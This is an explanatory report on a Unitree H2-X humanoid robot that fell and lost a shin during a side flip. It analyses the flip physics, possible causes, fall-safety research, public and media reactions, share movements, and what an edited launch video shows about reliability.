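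TechWeb is partly right. A controller for a flip also depends on sensors that may misread the robot's tilt and on motors that may deliver less than it commands, and landing involves hard contact with the ground. But Wang's warning is so general that it applies to almost any robot that falls over. Confirming it in this case would require data showing that the H2-X's sensor readings or movements differed from what the controller expected, and no one has published such data.

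The warning covers the detached leg even less well. Faulty commands can make a robot fall, but whether its shin stays attached when it hits the floor depends on mechanical strength. The leg is more awkward for the other half of Wang's argument, that AI companies will provide the intelligence and Unitree the dependable body, because the part that failed in public belonged to the body. However, one broken joint on a new model doesn't refute that plan.

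### Unitree's silence and the weeks that followed

Bianews reported on the morning of 24 October that Unitree had made no public statement about the fall, and TechWeb reported the same a day later. Global Times contacted the company on Sunday 25 October and got no reply. Unitree may have stayed silent because it was still examining the robot, or because it preferred not to draw attention to the clip.

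Two weeks later, on 5 November, Wang spoke at a forum on humanoid robots during the Hongqiao International Economic Forum. He repeated that matching models to the physical world was the main bottleneck and said he expected a solution within one to two years. Phoenix Tech's *王兴兴谈物理AI最大瓶颈* (2026) reports that he again cited grasping and assembly, where a robot can recognise the object and plan the movement correctly but still fail over the last few centimetres or millimetres. He had given the same diagnosis in nearly the same words in August. The report does not mention the H2-X or its leg.

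Since the launch, no reports have emerged of a price, sale date or full specification for the H2-X, a public repeat of the side flip, or an explanation of the fall. A short post about any of these on a Chinese platform could have escaped wider notice.

Unitree could probably answer most of the open questions. Robots of this kind usually record their joint angles, motor currents and body tilt many times a second, and the company presumably has both halves of the broken joint. The recordings could show whether the knee stopped responding before the robot began to topple, and the broken surfaces could show whether a part cracked gradually or broke suddenly.

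## Why the robot could lose its balance and its leg

There is no known published examination of the broken H2-X, so every proposed cause is a hypothesis. Mechanics and tests on similar robots can still show which causes would be large enough to matter.

The robot missed its landing and then lost a lower leg. The first was a failure of control and the second a failure of structure. They need separate explanations because a robot with sound knees can still land badly, and a bad landing doesn't usually break off a leg.

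### Take-off, flight and landing

Most of a side flip depends on the push-off, which lasts perhaps a fifth of a second. Once the feet leave the floor, the robot can't push against anything. Gravity brings it down on schedule but pulls evenly on the whole body, so it neither speeds up nor slows down the turn. The robot keeps the angular momentum, or quantity of turning, that it had at take-off:

$$L = I\omega$$

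Here $\omega$ is the rate of turn and $I$ is the moment of inertia, which grows as the body's mass moves further from the axis of rotation. $L$ stays constant in the air, but the robot can change $I$, so it turns faster when it tucks in its arms and legs and slows down when it stretches them out.

Nobody has published the timing of the H2-X's flip, but other robots' flips give a guide. *OmniRetarget* (2025) describes a humanoid that flipped off a wall in about 0.5 s, turning at up to 15 radians (860 degrees) a second, and succeeded in all five attempts. The robot bicycle in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) did a front flip in 0.8 s. If the H2-X takes 0.7 s, it must leave the floor at about 3.4 m/s, rise about 60 cm, and turn an average of half a degree every millisecond.

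At that speed, small errors at take-off cause large errors at landing. A robot that takes off with 5% too little angular momentum lands 18 degrees short of a full turn. If its upward speed is also 5% too low, it lands 5% sooner and about 35 degrees short.

The robot can correct some of this by staying tucked for longer. Suppose that tucking reduces its moment of inertia by 40%, and that the planned flip has it tucked for 0.5 s and stretched out for 0.2 s. To make up for a 5% shortage of angular momentum, it must stay tucked for about 0.58 s, which leaves 0.12 s to extend its legs for landing. A 10% shortage would leave about 0.03 s, too little to straighten a leg. A tighter tuck would also help, if the robot could manage one. The bicycle in *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots* had to fold as close to its limit as possible just to complete the turn.

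The robot is also still turning when it lands, at about 350 degrees a second on these assumptions. The floor stops the turn by pushing up on feet that are to one side of the centre of mass. For a body of this size, with a moment of inertia of perhaps 12 kg·m², the feet need to land about 30 cm to the side. If they land 3 cm out of place, roughly a tenth of the spin remains, leaving aside friction.

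With its feet that far to the side, the robot lands leaning about 17 degrees, so one foot touches the ground first. If the feet are 30 cm apart, that foot lands about 25 milliseconds before the other, unless the robot bends that leg more.

Even after the spin stops, a small lean can topple the robot. If its centre of mass is a metre above the ground and the outer edges of its feet are 20 cm to either side of it, the robot topples once it leans more than about 11 degrees sideways, unless it takes a step. A sideways step is awkward because the leg that needs to move is carrying the weight.

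### Delays, soft mats and hot motors

At half a degree per millisecond, the robot turns about 5 degrees during a 10 ms delay, nearly half of that 11-degree margin. The controller in *OmniXtreme*, the joint paper from Unitree and its partner institute, took about 10 ms to compute each command on the G1's own computer and issued one every 20 ms, so a robot in mid-flip would turn about 10 degrees between commands.

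A constant delay does little harm because the controller trains with similar delays and learns to allow for them. An unexpected delay, from an overloaded computer or a lost message, is more dangerous. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a G1 can fall with less damage, lists delay among six main causes of falls identified in hardware experiments. The others are noisy sensors, shoves, slips, trips, and a body that behaves differently from the simulated one. The study concerned walking, but every cause on the list except a shove could also spoil a flip.

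*OmniRetarget* notes that the wall flip also requires a rotation sensor that can measure more than 15 radians a second. A sensor with a lower limit would under-report the turn, and the controller would prepare for landing too late. Unitree has been making robots flip since 2024, so it's unlikely to have overlooked this.

Soft flooring is a more likely explanation. The H2-X performed on mats, which cushion a fall but also make one more likely. If a mat absorbs 10% of the push-off energy, the take-off speed drops by about 5%, enough to leave the robot 18 degrees short of a full rotation. On landing, a foot that sinks 3 cm into the mat meets firm resistance about 10 ms late. The mat may also sink more under one edge of the foot than the other, tilting the ankle.

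*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a test of a G1 on a soft mattress, which it had not trained on. The robot kept its balance while it squatted or moved its arms with both feet planted, but stable walking would have needed dedicated training. A flip depends on the floor much more than walking does. The training variations listed in *OmniXtreme* include grip, bounce and small steps, but not softness. Unitree may well have trained or rehearsed the H2-X on the same mats, which would make this explanation much weaker.

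The push-off also places a heavy load on the battery. To accelerate 70 kg to 3.4 m/s over a 30 cm rise, the motors must deliver about 3.5 kW, which requires about 54 amps from the H2's battery, not counting losses. A battery's voltage drops under such a load and as the battery empties, and the lower voltage reduces an electric motor's top speed.

Unitree lists a maximum of 75.6 V for the H2's battery, and its figures for energy and charge imply an average of 64.8 V, or 14% less. In the OmniXtreme model of the G1's knee, a 14% drop in voltage would reduce torque at 16 radians a second from about 91 to 55 N·m, a loss of 40%. A robot could therefore complete a flip in rehearsal on a full battery but fail later in the day on a partly drained one.

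Heat has a similar effect. Copper windings have about 20% more resistance when they are 50°C hotter, and motor electronics usually limit the current to a hot motor to protect it. The H2-X attempted its flip during a kung fu routine, so its legs had already been working.

If hard braking triggered a protective cut-out, the leg would go limp just when it had to bear the robot's weight. Even after *OmniXtreme* trained its controller to brake less sharply, only 12 of 15 acrobatic trials succeeded, the lowest rate of any group of movements.

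*AGILE* (2026), which describes training humanoids for several tasks, including dancing and standing up, reports similar problems during development. The main ones were inaccurate models of the motors and of contact with the ground, and controllers that commanded movements real motors couldn't follow.

An error at push-off seems more likely than a late signal in mid-air. The robot has the whole flight to detect and partly correct a late signal, but a weak push limits the rest of the movement. However, the available footage doesn't show how fast the H2-X left the floor, and a badly placed foot could have caused the fall even after a perfect flight.

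### The load on the legs

The force of a landing depends on how far the robot travels while it stops. If a robot of mass $m$ falls a height $h$ and stops over a distance $d$, the average force from the ground is

$$F = mg\,\frac{h+d}{d}$$

If a 70 kg robot falls 0.5 m, slightly less than it would in the flip above, and bends its legs by 0.1 m as it lands, the average landing force is about 4,100 N. If its legs stay stiff and it stops within 0.02 m, the average force is about 17,900 N, equal to the weight of 1.8 tonnes. The peak force could be twice the average in each case.

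The robot therefore needs to land with legs that bend under load, but not too easily. The H2's thigh and calf are 1.045 m long together. If they are equal in length and the knees are bent 20 degrees at touchdown, a body descending at 3.1 m/s bends them further at about 34 radians a second. In the OmniXtreme model, the G1's knee has no driving torque left at 22.7 radians a second. The H2's limit is not public, but a leg that straight at landing would probably act as if it were rigid for an instant.

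When bent at 45 degrees, the knees need to fold at only about 16 radians a second, but they have less leverage. Two knees exerting 360 N·m each could stop the fall after bending about another 37 degrees, though one knee alone could not. The hip and ankle would help, but if the robot comes down mostly on one foot, that leg may still collapse, and the robot would then fall towards that side.

None of this yet explains a detached shin. A knee motor drives the joint in one direction, the one in which the shin swings forwards and backwards. A sideways force bends the leg about a different axis. If 2,000 N pushes sideways on the shin 0.4 m below the knee, the bending load is

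$$2000 \times 0.4 = 800\ \text{N·m}$$

The motor can do nothing to resist or soften this load, so the pins, bearings and housing have to carry all of it.

A bad side flip can easily produce a force of that size. If one foot takes 4,100 N and grips the mat well enough to support half that force sideways, the sideways force can reach just over 2,000 N. A leaning shin can produce the same effect without any friction. If 4,100 N pushes straight up on a shin leaning 30 degrees to the side, the bending load at the same distance is about 820 N·m.

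Unitree uses crossed roller bearings in the H2's joints. Alternate rollers lie at right angles, so one compact ring can resist tilting as well as direct pushes. If the ring at the knee is 10 cm across, which is a guess, 800 N·m would put a force of about 8,000 N on each side. That force could break the bolts or the thin metal around the bearing even if the bearing itself withstands it.

According to the reports, the leg came off after the robot fell, but a simple topple would be much harder on the head than on the knee. If a stiff body 1.82 m tall topples sideways from rest, its head hits the floor at over 7 m/s, while its knee, half a metre up, hits at only about 2 m/s. The knee probably failed because the leg was trapped under the body, the foot gripped the mat while the body rolled over it, or the landing had already damaged the joint.

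### The explanations that TechWeb reported

TechWeb gives three possible causes for the broken leg, which it attributes to unnamed media and technical analysts.

One explanation is that a joint pin sheared. By this explanation, a landing produces several thousand newtons, and a sensor delay of a few milliseconds could overload the pin. The force is about right, but a steel pin 10 mm thick typically withstands more than 30,000 N before it shears, well above even the stiff landing's average of 17,900 N. To break, the pin would have to be considerably thinner, already cracked, or bent as well as sheared. The H2's bearings also suggest that its shin is attached to a rotating ring rather than a single pin, although a linkage in the leg may contain pins.

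The delay is the weaker part of this explanation. A robot landing at 3.1 m/s travels about 1.6 cm during a 5 ms delay. Losing that much of a 10 cm stopping distance would raise the average force by about a sixth, from about 4,100 to 4,800 N, which is hardly enough to break a sound joint. The joint's inner control loop also works like a spring and starts to yield without waiting for the main controller. A delay could have done more harm indirectly, by making the robot land at the wrong angle.

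Another proposed cause is light construction with little strength in reserve. TechWeb writes that the legs very probably contain carbon fibre, but this is a guess. Unitree doesn't list carbon fibre among the H2's materials and has published no materials list for the H2-X.

The point about reserve strength holds for any material. An acrobatic robot has to be light, which limits how thick its parts can be. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which reinforcement adds weight, the extra weight makes each impact more violent, and the robot then needs more reinforcement.

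Repeated impacts also use up a joint's reserve strength. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly dropped unprotected joints onto concrete from a height of 1 m, the joints survived the first drops but consistently failed after about 20, with bent structures or jammed gears. If the robot in Hangzhou had been through many rehearsals, its leg could have failed on the last flip even if earlier flips had been harder on it.

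TechWeb's remaining explanation, and the most useful, is that exerting a force and absorbing one are different abilities. When a robot kicks a door, its motors limit how hard it pushes. A knee exerting 360 N·m of torque can push with about 690 N at a foot half a metre away, although a swinging leg briefly hits harder. When the robot lands, the force depends on its weight, speed and stopping distance, and can far exceed what its motors can produce.

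Meng and colleagues measured the difference in more than 5,000 simulated falls. When a G1's walking controller kept running through the fall, the highest torque on any joint averaged 613 N·m, with a wide spread. On average, the worst-affected joint took more than 12 times the torque it was designed for. The highest force between neighbouring parts of the body averaged about 4,100 N. The H2 weighs roughly twice as much as the G1 and falls from higher up.

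TechWeb attributes the 360 N·m figure to the H2-X, but as Phoenix Tech points out, it is for the standard H2. Unitree calls it a peak torque on its page for a related model, the H2 Plus, so a joint may be able to hold it only briefly. It is also the figure for the strongest leg joint, which may be a hip rather than a knee. If the H2-X has stronger motors, they could slow a landing better, but they would not make the knee stronger sideways.

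### How the robot could survive a four-metre drop

A robot that drops 4 m in a film and breaks in a much lower fall the next day looks like a contradiction. The formula for landing force shows why it need not be. A 70 kg robot hits the ground at about 8.9 m/s after a 4 m drop, with eight times the energy of a half-metre fall. But if a thick mat gives way by 0.3 m and the robot folds and rolls through another 0.4 m, it has 0.7 m in which to stop:

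$$F = 70 \times 9.81 \times \frac{4 + 0.7}{0.7} \approx 4600\ \text{N}$$

That force is only slightly more than in the half-metre fall with bending legs, and about a quarter of the force with stiff legs. The stopping distances are guesses, but any soft landing from a height depends on stopping over a longer distance to reduce the force.

The direction of the landing matters at least as much. In the forward roll described by Guancha and by Liu and Zhu, the knees fold in the direction their motors control, and the load then passes to the arms, shoulders and back. The roll also turns some of the downward motion into forward motion, which the robot can lose gradually. In a failed side flip, the robot comes down across the direction its knees bend, possibly on one leg. The H2-X could therefore withstand forward rolls well and still be easily damaged by a failed side flip.

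The filmmakers could also choose thick mats for the drop. The Hangzhou mats were meant to cushion a landing on the feet, and nobody has reported their thickness. A mat that compresses by only a centimetre or two adds little to the stopping distance.

### Teaching robots to fall

People learn to fall by rolling, bending and using their arms, and engineers have tried to give robots the same skills. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) reviews earlier work, which mostly used movements designed in advance, such as bending the knees and stretching out the arms. Another method was to make the joints less stiff during a fall so that they gave way on impact. Most of this work dealt with slow robots falling forwards or backwards, whereas the H2-X was moving fast and fell sideways.

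Meng and colleagues' system uses a small neural network to detect falls that the robot can no longer prevent, based on its tilt, turning speed and joint angles. The network gives an average warning of 0.41 s before impact and a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states. A second controller then takes over. It was trained by reinforcement learning to minimise landing damage, with penalties for hard contact, high joint torque and high forces between neighbouring parts. The robot learned to lower its pelvis, brace with its elbows and turn its hands away from the floor.

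In simulation, this reduced the highest contact force by 68.3% and the highest joint torque by 78.4%, compared with leaving the walking controller on. For a real G1, Meng and colleagues report impulse, which is force multiplied by time. It was 22.1% lower than when the robot let its joints go slack, at 286 N·s instead of 367. A falling robot has a certain amount of momentum to lose, so no technique can reduce the impulse very much, but a good fall lowers the peak force by spreading the impulse over a longer time. In simulation, compared with the same slack joints, impulse was 18% lower and peak force was 59% lower. The real test is consistent with the simulation, but it does not confirm the large reductions in peak force.

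Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained one controller to prevent falls where possible, soften those it couldn't prevent, and then stand up. When they suddenly unbalanced a G1, it redirected the fall sideways, cushioned it with an arm and got up.

It is unclear whether either method could have saved the H2-X's leg. The robot may have had time to react between the bad landing and hitting the floor. But a fall detector trained on walking would probably classify a flip as a fall, since the robot is upside down for part of it. Meng and colleagues had to retrain their detector even for a different walking style. Neither method can undo damage from the landing itself.

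Researchers also differ on which parts a robot can sacrifice in a fall. Meng and colleagues treat contact with the head or hands as 1,000 times as serious as contact with a shin, because sensors and fingers are expensive and fragile. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that there is less room for such sacrifices. A person can accept a bruised leg to save the head, but one broken knee or wrist stops a commercial robot until somebody repairs it. A robot meant to guard people is nearly useless after losing a shin, at least until it is repaired.

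### Padding and parts that give way

Wang, Zhang and colleagues padded the robot instead. Their material is soft in ordinary movement but stiffens within a millisecond of an impact, which spreads and absorbs the shock. In a standard test with a 5 kg weight dropped from 1 m, the peak force was 86.8 kN without padding, 25.8 kN with 6 mm of the material and 11.2 kN with 12 mm. Ordinary rubber or silica gel had to be about twice as thick to reduce the force as much.

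They then tested a 42 kg humanoid, the PM01. Without pads, it was severely damaged after one or two fast falls, such as sideways slips, with cracked housings, failed circuit boards and jammed or broken joints. With pads, it survived more than 30 falls, as well as drops of 3 m, tumbles down stairs and a power cut in the middle of a front flip. Staff from EngineAI, which makes the robot, co-wrote the paper, so an independent repeat would be useful, but the difference between the padded and unpadded results is large.

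The Hangzhou accident looks fairly ordinary beside the results for unpadded robots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that damage concentrates on the sides of the body and near protruding joints, both in 1,300 simulated falls and on robots that had already broken. A hard sideways fall is the kind most likely to break an unprotected humanoid, although a detached shin is an unusually visible result.

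Padding would help protect a knee that struck the floor, but it would do much less if the knee broke because the foot caught and the shin bent sideways, since the force would then reach the joint through the leg. To protect against that, engineers need to build some give into the load-bearing parts themselves, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose as future work. A simple version is a deliberately weak link, such as a cheap pin that breaks at a set load and protects the gearbox. A shin that came off at such a link would be easy to replace, but Unitree has not mentioned fitting such a link.

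A leg flexible enough to survive every fall wastes energy at push-off and makes the foot's position less certain, so the robot would probably fall more often. Padding avoids most of these problems because it sits outside the robot's structure. In the PM01 tests, it neither reduced the joints' range of movement nor noticeably heated the motors during ten minutes of walking.

### What the joint and the logs would settle

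If the metal in the broken joint cracked gradually under repeated loads, the fracture surface would usually have a smooth area with fine curved lines, next to a rougher area where the remaining metal broke. A single overload leaves the whole surface rough or torn. A sheared pin has a flat face across it. Stretched bolts on one side of the joint would point to sideways bending, and loose bolts with undamaged threads would suggest poor assembly. Examining the parts would also quickly show whether the leg contained any carbon fibre.

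The robot's logs would show why it missed the landing. Engineers could compare its turning speed at take-off with the planned speed to tell whether the push was too weak or something went wrong in the air. They could test the electrical explanations by checking battery voltage, motor temperatures and any protective cut-outs, and use the timestamps of sensor readings and commands to find any unexpected delay.

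Signals from the ankle's sensors could show whether the robot lost its balance or its leg first. The sensors are below the knee, so their signals would stop when the shin's cables separated. If the broken leg helped cause the fall, that would happen within a few milliseconds of the foot touching the mat. If the robot fell with its leg still attached, it would happen only when the body hit the floor.

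## How people in China and abroad reacted

Some of the praise for the H2-X appeared on the day it fell, possibly after the fall. People were still sharing the launch video on Thursday 22 October, and the main news reports about the broken leg did not come out until the weekend.

### Enthusiasm for the video

On the Thursday, the topic "Unitree robot demonstrated lifting a car to rescue people" reached the trending list on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. In its launch report, Global Times quotes a user, Wangxiumeihui, who found the rescue scene "very practical". Another hoped one humanoid guard would some day be enough to watch the house. A third recalled that three years ago "this thing could hardly stand steady", and looked forward to the Spring Festival Gala, the televised New Year show in which Unitree's robots have performed several times.

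A more cautious user, Lu Xixin, thought robot guards were a natural development but wrote that the key was control technology, "to do good, not harm".

Global Times published these comments at about five in the afternoon. Its article includes remarks from Wang Xingxing's speech in Hangzhou that day, but doesn't mention a robot falling at the same event. Two hours later, Xinhua published *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), a short English post praising how the H2-X "takes a 4-meter drop in stride" and asking readers which move impressed them most. The robot may already have lost its leg by then, but the hour of the fall is uncertain and the footage may not have spread yet, so neither outlet necessarily knew about it.

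The two X posts in the Global Times report are less enthusiastic. Ray Wang, writing in Japanese, mostly described what the robot was for. Darius Dawid called the eight-hour endurance impressive but thought that autonomy, safety and reliability would help decide the future of humanoids. "Now show us what this machine can do in real world," Dawid wrote. The Hangzhou demonstration showed only a small part of this, on a stage with mats rather than in a real-world setting.

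Journalists in both South Korea and China had doubts before the robot fell. In South Korea, Kim pointed out that Unitree had not explained how it produced the movements. In China, Phoenix Tech published its warning about the rescue scenes in bold type on the afternoon of the launch.

### Jokes, criticism and defence after the fall

According to Bianews, many users joked that the guardian robot could not even guard itself. The joke undercuts Unitree's advertising, which promoted the H2-X as a machine that helps people in danger, because a robot with one leg needs help itself. If it weighs about as much as the standard H2, carrying it away would probably take two people. The joke does less damage to the idea of a robot guard, since a robot could watch a door or call the police without ever attempting a side flip.

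The critics quoted in the Global Times report on the fall were more constructive. A Weibo user called "Qiuyezhiyin" asked for a more rigid structure, but that may be the wrong remedy, since a leg that flexes slightly spreads the force of an impact. Another user argued that designers should consider material strength and safety margins as well as speed, and should test extensively for safety. Some users accepted that the H2-X was not yet in mass production but still wanted such errors minimized.

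The case for more testing is strong for a robot intended for security work, because it has to work close to people. If it falls, its heavy body, and perhaps a loose metal shin, could hit them. Unitree also makes enough robots to afford breaking prototypes in private, which is a cheap way to find weak joints.

股友951015ng23 (2026) posted a harsher criticism on Eastmoney's forum for Unitree's shareholders on the evening of 24 October. The poster asked whether a somersault was really so hard, and saw only two explanations for the broken leg. Either Unitree had not taken its own conference seriously, which would be a problem of attitude, or its earlier data had never shown that the leg could break, which would be a problem with the product.

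The post leaves out a third explanation. Unitree's engineers may have known that the flip sometimes failed and decided that the risk was acceptable for a show. That risk would be reasonable for an entertainer, such as a circus performer, but it is harder to excuse the day after advertising the robot as a bodyguard. The critic is also right that Unitree chose the robot, the movement and the floor, so it had more control over the conditions than any guard would have.

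Defenders argued that glitches are natural in a developing technology. The user "Nana" told Global Times readers that one mishap was no reason to reject robotics as a whole, but also saw room for improvement in the motion software and mechanical design.

The strongest defence is that public failures are a sign of honesty. A company that shows only edited films can hide how often its robots fall, while a live attempt at a hard movement gives people something to judge. The robot was also a new model, an exhibition mat is a relatively safe place for a joint to fail, and nobody is reported to have been hurt.

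How well this defence works depends largely on whether the H2-X is a prototype or a product. Unitree has announced no price or sale date, which suggests a prototype. But it also advertised an endurance figure, named security and rescue as the robot's purposes and told users how to treat it, as a company would with a product. If the H2-X is a prototype, the fall is easy to forgive, but Unitree advertised it as a guardian too early. The advertising would be more natural for a product, but then the broken leg would matter more.

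Another forum user, 股友9HC2687076 (2026), compared humanoids with driverless cars, which also had frequent accidents at first. The post misdates the fall to the 21st, says that accidents will not stop technological progress, and ends with patriotic slogans. The comparison has some merit, since engineers learned a good deal from early crashes about what their cars failed to detect, and some companies now carry paying passengers without a driver.

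But the history of driverless cars also supports the critics. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the following year, although the technology survived. Regulators also required permits and crash reports as driverless cars developed. Such rules are only beginning for humanoids. Zhang (2026) reports in *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* that China has approved its first six national standards for them, which take effect on 1 April 2027.

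These reactions are thin evidence of what the public thought. The opinions on the fall quoted above come from six people at most, on platforms with many millions of users, and nobody seems to have surveyed users more widely. Global Times writes that "most users" on Weibo were amazed by the launch video, but gives no count. Its reporters also chose which comments to quote. All three of those on the fall suggest improvements and none makes fun of Unitree, although Bianews attributes the joke it quotes to many users.

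Weibo also removes posts, both on its own initiative and at the government's request. The fall was evidently not a forbidden subject, since a state-owned newspaper covered it and quoted criticism. But Weibo could have removed angrier posts, or posts accusing Unitree of deceiving people, before a reporter saw them. The forum posts have a different bias, because people who write on a company's share forum often own the shares or have lost money on them.

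### How the outlets framed it

Global Times covered the fall as a business story about "mixed reactions". It gave critics and defenders roughly equal space, noted that Unitree did not reply, and ended with the rise in the company's shares. A reader who knew nothing else would probably conclude that the fall was a small embarrassment for a successful company.

Guancha's headline is much more lurid, but its article is restrained. It reports the fall alongside Wang's remarks about the difficulty of moving from demonstrations to practical use, and it quotes no jokes and proposes no causes. It also cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Research and education, performances and government data collection accounted for 69% of them, down from 83.8% in 2025.

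These figures help explain why a broken leg can be funny and do little commercial harm. For a university or a theatre, it means a repair bill and perhaps a cancelled show. Buyers who want a robot for security or rescue would have more reason to worry, but they are part of the remaining 31%, which also includes factories, shops and all other buyers.

Bianews put the most emphasis on the contrast between the fall and the advertising. It described an internet-wide dispute over whether robots were practical, but the single joke it included is weak evidence of one. TechWeb treated the fall as an engineering problem and gave more space to possible causes than to public opinion. Its approach was more ambitious but relied on unnamed analysts.

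Phoenix, the Chinese portal whose technology desk had been very careful about the video, carried both the Bianews and Guancha reports of the fall. They appeared on its platform for outside contributors, with a notice that Phoenix only provided storage. Someone searching for Phoenix's view of the fall could easily mistake these reports for it.

Foreign coverage of the fall is harder to find than foreign coverage of the video, which reached news sites in at least Poland, Russia, India, South Korea and the United States. The clip of the fall may have reached fewer foreign editors, or reached them on a busy weekend. Lack of interest in broken robots is unlikely to be the reason. In August, Landymore (2026) gleefully described another Chinese robot in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, which hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and showered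 sparks.

### Few experts commented

None of the four main Chinese accounts of the fall quotes a named roboticist. A roboticist could have told readers whether losing a shin is rare or common in laboratories. Specialists had some reason to keep quiet, since a short clip shows too little for a confident diagnosis and many university laboratories buy their robots from Unitree.

The commentators named in the wider coverage discussed the industry or Unitree's shares. Before the video came out, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Zhang that investors were pricing in future growth too early, and that the main obstacle to sales was a mismatch between the technology's maturity and customers' needs. Zhu Feida, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University (SMU), made a similar point about the fall in Unitree's share price after its listing. According to SMU's summary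 of his view, the company's innovation is real but its commercial progress had fallen short of market expectations.

A month after the fall, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that humanoids still had problems with reliability, adaptability and production costs. *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally* (Zhang, 2026) quotes him without mentioning the H2-X. These remarks are consistent with the critics' complaints, but none of the three men was commenting on the broken leg.

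### A volatile share

Unitree's shares rose 20% on Friday 23 October, the day after the robot fell. This is the daily limit on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Bianews presented the rise as the capital market's verdict, in contrast to the public argument over whether robots are practical. The history of the shares makes this interpretation doubtful.

Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each, as China Daily reported before the listing. They opened at 1,100 yuan when trading began on 19 August and closed that day at 845 yuan, 460% above the offer price. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at about $66 billion, more than Baidu or JD.com. That figure matches the opening price; at the closing price, the company was worth nearer $50 billion.

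The shares then fell for two months, reaching a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October. By then, investors who had bought at the opening price had lost 63%, while those who had received shares in the original offer still had more than two and a half times their money. Reuters' *China robot maker Unitree's post-listing slump sparks bubble fears* quotes a small investor who supported Chinese innovation but objected to others growing rich at the expense of people like him. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, said in Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) that after the hype, profitability would be the ultimate test.

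The shares began to recover before the launch video was released. On Monday 19 October, they rose 16.15% to 495.92 yuan. They gained only about 5% more over the next three days, which included the launch and the robot's fall, and ended Thursday at 520 yuan. On Friday they jumped to 624 yuan. Slightly more than half of the rise from the October low came before Friday.

Eastmoney's *宇树科技-W10月23日龙虎榜数据* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest prices of Unitree's shares on Friday at 24.3% of Thursday's close. The highest price was 624 yuan, so the lowest must have been about 498, more than 4% below Thursday's close. That dip may not have been a reaction to the broken leg, because the whole market moved in much the same way. *20CM！688836，上市后首次涨停！* (2026), from the Chinese financial site JRJ, reports that more than 5,000 shares were falling before an afternoon rally left more than 4,000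 rising. The STAR Market's composite index gained 3.68% after being down by as much as 5%.

Bianews was wrong to write that Unitree rose "against the trend" (逆势). The market also rose, though much less than Unitree's shares, and several other robotics companies also reached their daily limits. Yicai's *宇树科技股价突破600元关口* (2026) reported that Unitree was up more than 17% shortly after two o'clock, during the general rally.

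Financial reporters gave several reasons for the rise in share prices. JRJ's *宇树科技封死首个20cm涨停* (2026) emphasised Wang's optimistic speech and the demonstration of a G1 controlled by GPT-6. It also cited official figures showing that online robot sales had grown 22.6% in the first three quarters, and described the rise as a natural rebound after a steep decline. Another JRJ report cited news from abroad that Tesla had told shareholders its Optimus humanoid was ready for mass production, that Nvidia had expanded its robotics software, and that OpenAI was recruiting a robotics team. Caijing's *A股人形机器人概念股爆发* (2026) pointed to a new government policy promoting robots in shops, logistics and homes.

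None of these explanations includes the H2-X, either the car rescue as a cause of the rise or the broken leg as a limit on it. With so much other news in one week, it's impossible to isolate the effect of either.

The 20% daily limit makes this harder still. If good news would have lifted the shares by 26% on Friday, and worry about the leg would have reduced that to 22%, they would have closed up 20% either way. Many buyers may also not have known about the fall, since the main news reports appeared over the weekend, when the exchange was closed.

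Share prices the following week are a slightly better test of how investors reacted. By Tuesday 27 October, the shares had gained more than 60%, according to CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026). Even measured from the lowest price of 15 October, that puts them above 646 yuan, so they had risen further after the weekend's reports. Investors evidently did not rush to sell because of the robot's fall. They may have thought it unimportant, thought other factors outweighed it, or not thought about it.

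The price also reflects the decisions of relatively few people. Eastmoney reports that 28.08% of the tradable shares changed hands on Friday, for 4.77 billion yuan. At that day's prices, those figures imply that only about 30 million shares, or 7 to 8% of the company, were tradable. With so few shares available, enthusiastic buyers can raise the price a lot, and the owners of the other shares cannot sell in response.

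Professional analysts were much less enthusiastic. JRJ reports that Nomura had set a target price of 370 yuan, and that JPMorgan had advised clients to hold relatively little of the stock and set a target of 300, less than half of Friday's close. JPMorgan's main worries were the stock's very high price relative to expected sales, new competitors and American export controls. Unitree's profit excluding one-off items had fallen 19% in the first half of the year, although revenue rose by nearly half. An investor could therefore think the shares badly overpriced whether or not an H2-X could land a flip.

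The share price later moved just as abruptly, although there were no reports of another robot losing a leg. The shares briefly reached 809 yuan on 10 November, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026). By 20 November they had fallen by more than a quarter, to 590, and on the 23rd they rose by the daily limit again, to 708. Ma attributed part of that rally to sentiment and short-term speculation.

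## What an edited video and one live failure say about reliability

If Unitree's note about real footage is true, an H2-X managed every stunt in the launch video at least once. The video gives little evidence of how often the robot succeeds, because a film crew can repeat a scene until it works and discard the other takes.

### What a good take proves

Suppose a robot lands a certain move with probability $p$ and the crew films it $n$ times. The chance of at least one good take is

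$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A move that works half the time has a $1-0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes. For a move that works only one time in ten, 29 takes give a 95% chance of at least one success.

Cutting between scenes helps too. The launch video has about eight scenes. A robot that succeeds at each scene half the time would get through all eight in a row about once in 256 tries. If the crew shoots the scenes separately, with up to ten takes each, it has a 99.2% chance of finishing the film and needs about 16 takes on average.

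A robot that lands its moves 99% of the time would produce the same film as one that lands them 50% of the time. To tell them apart, a viewer would have to know the number of takes, which Unitree hasn't disclosed. Even one first-attempt success would be only about twice as likely from the 99% robot as from the 50% one, though five in a row would be about 30 times as likely.

The video does make very low success rates improbable. At a 1% success rate, the crew would need an average of 100 attempts to film one successful four-metre drop, and would probably run out of working robots before then.

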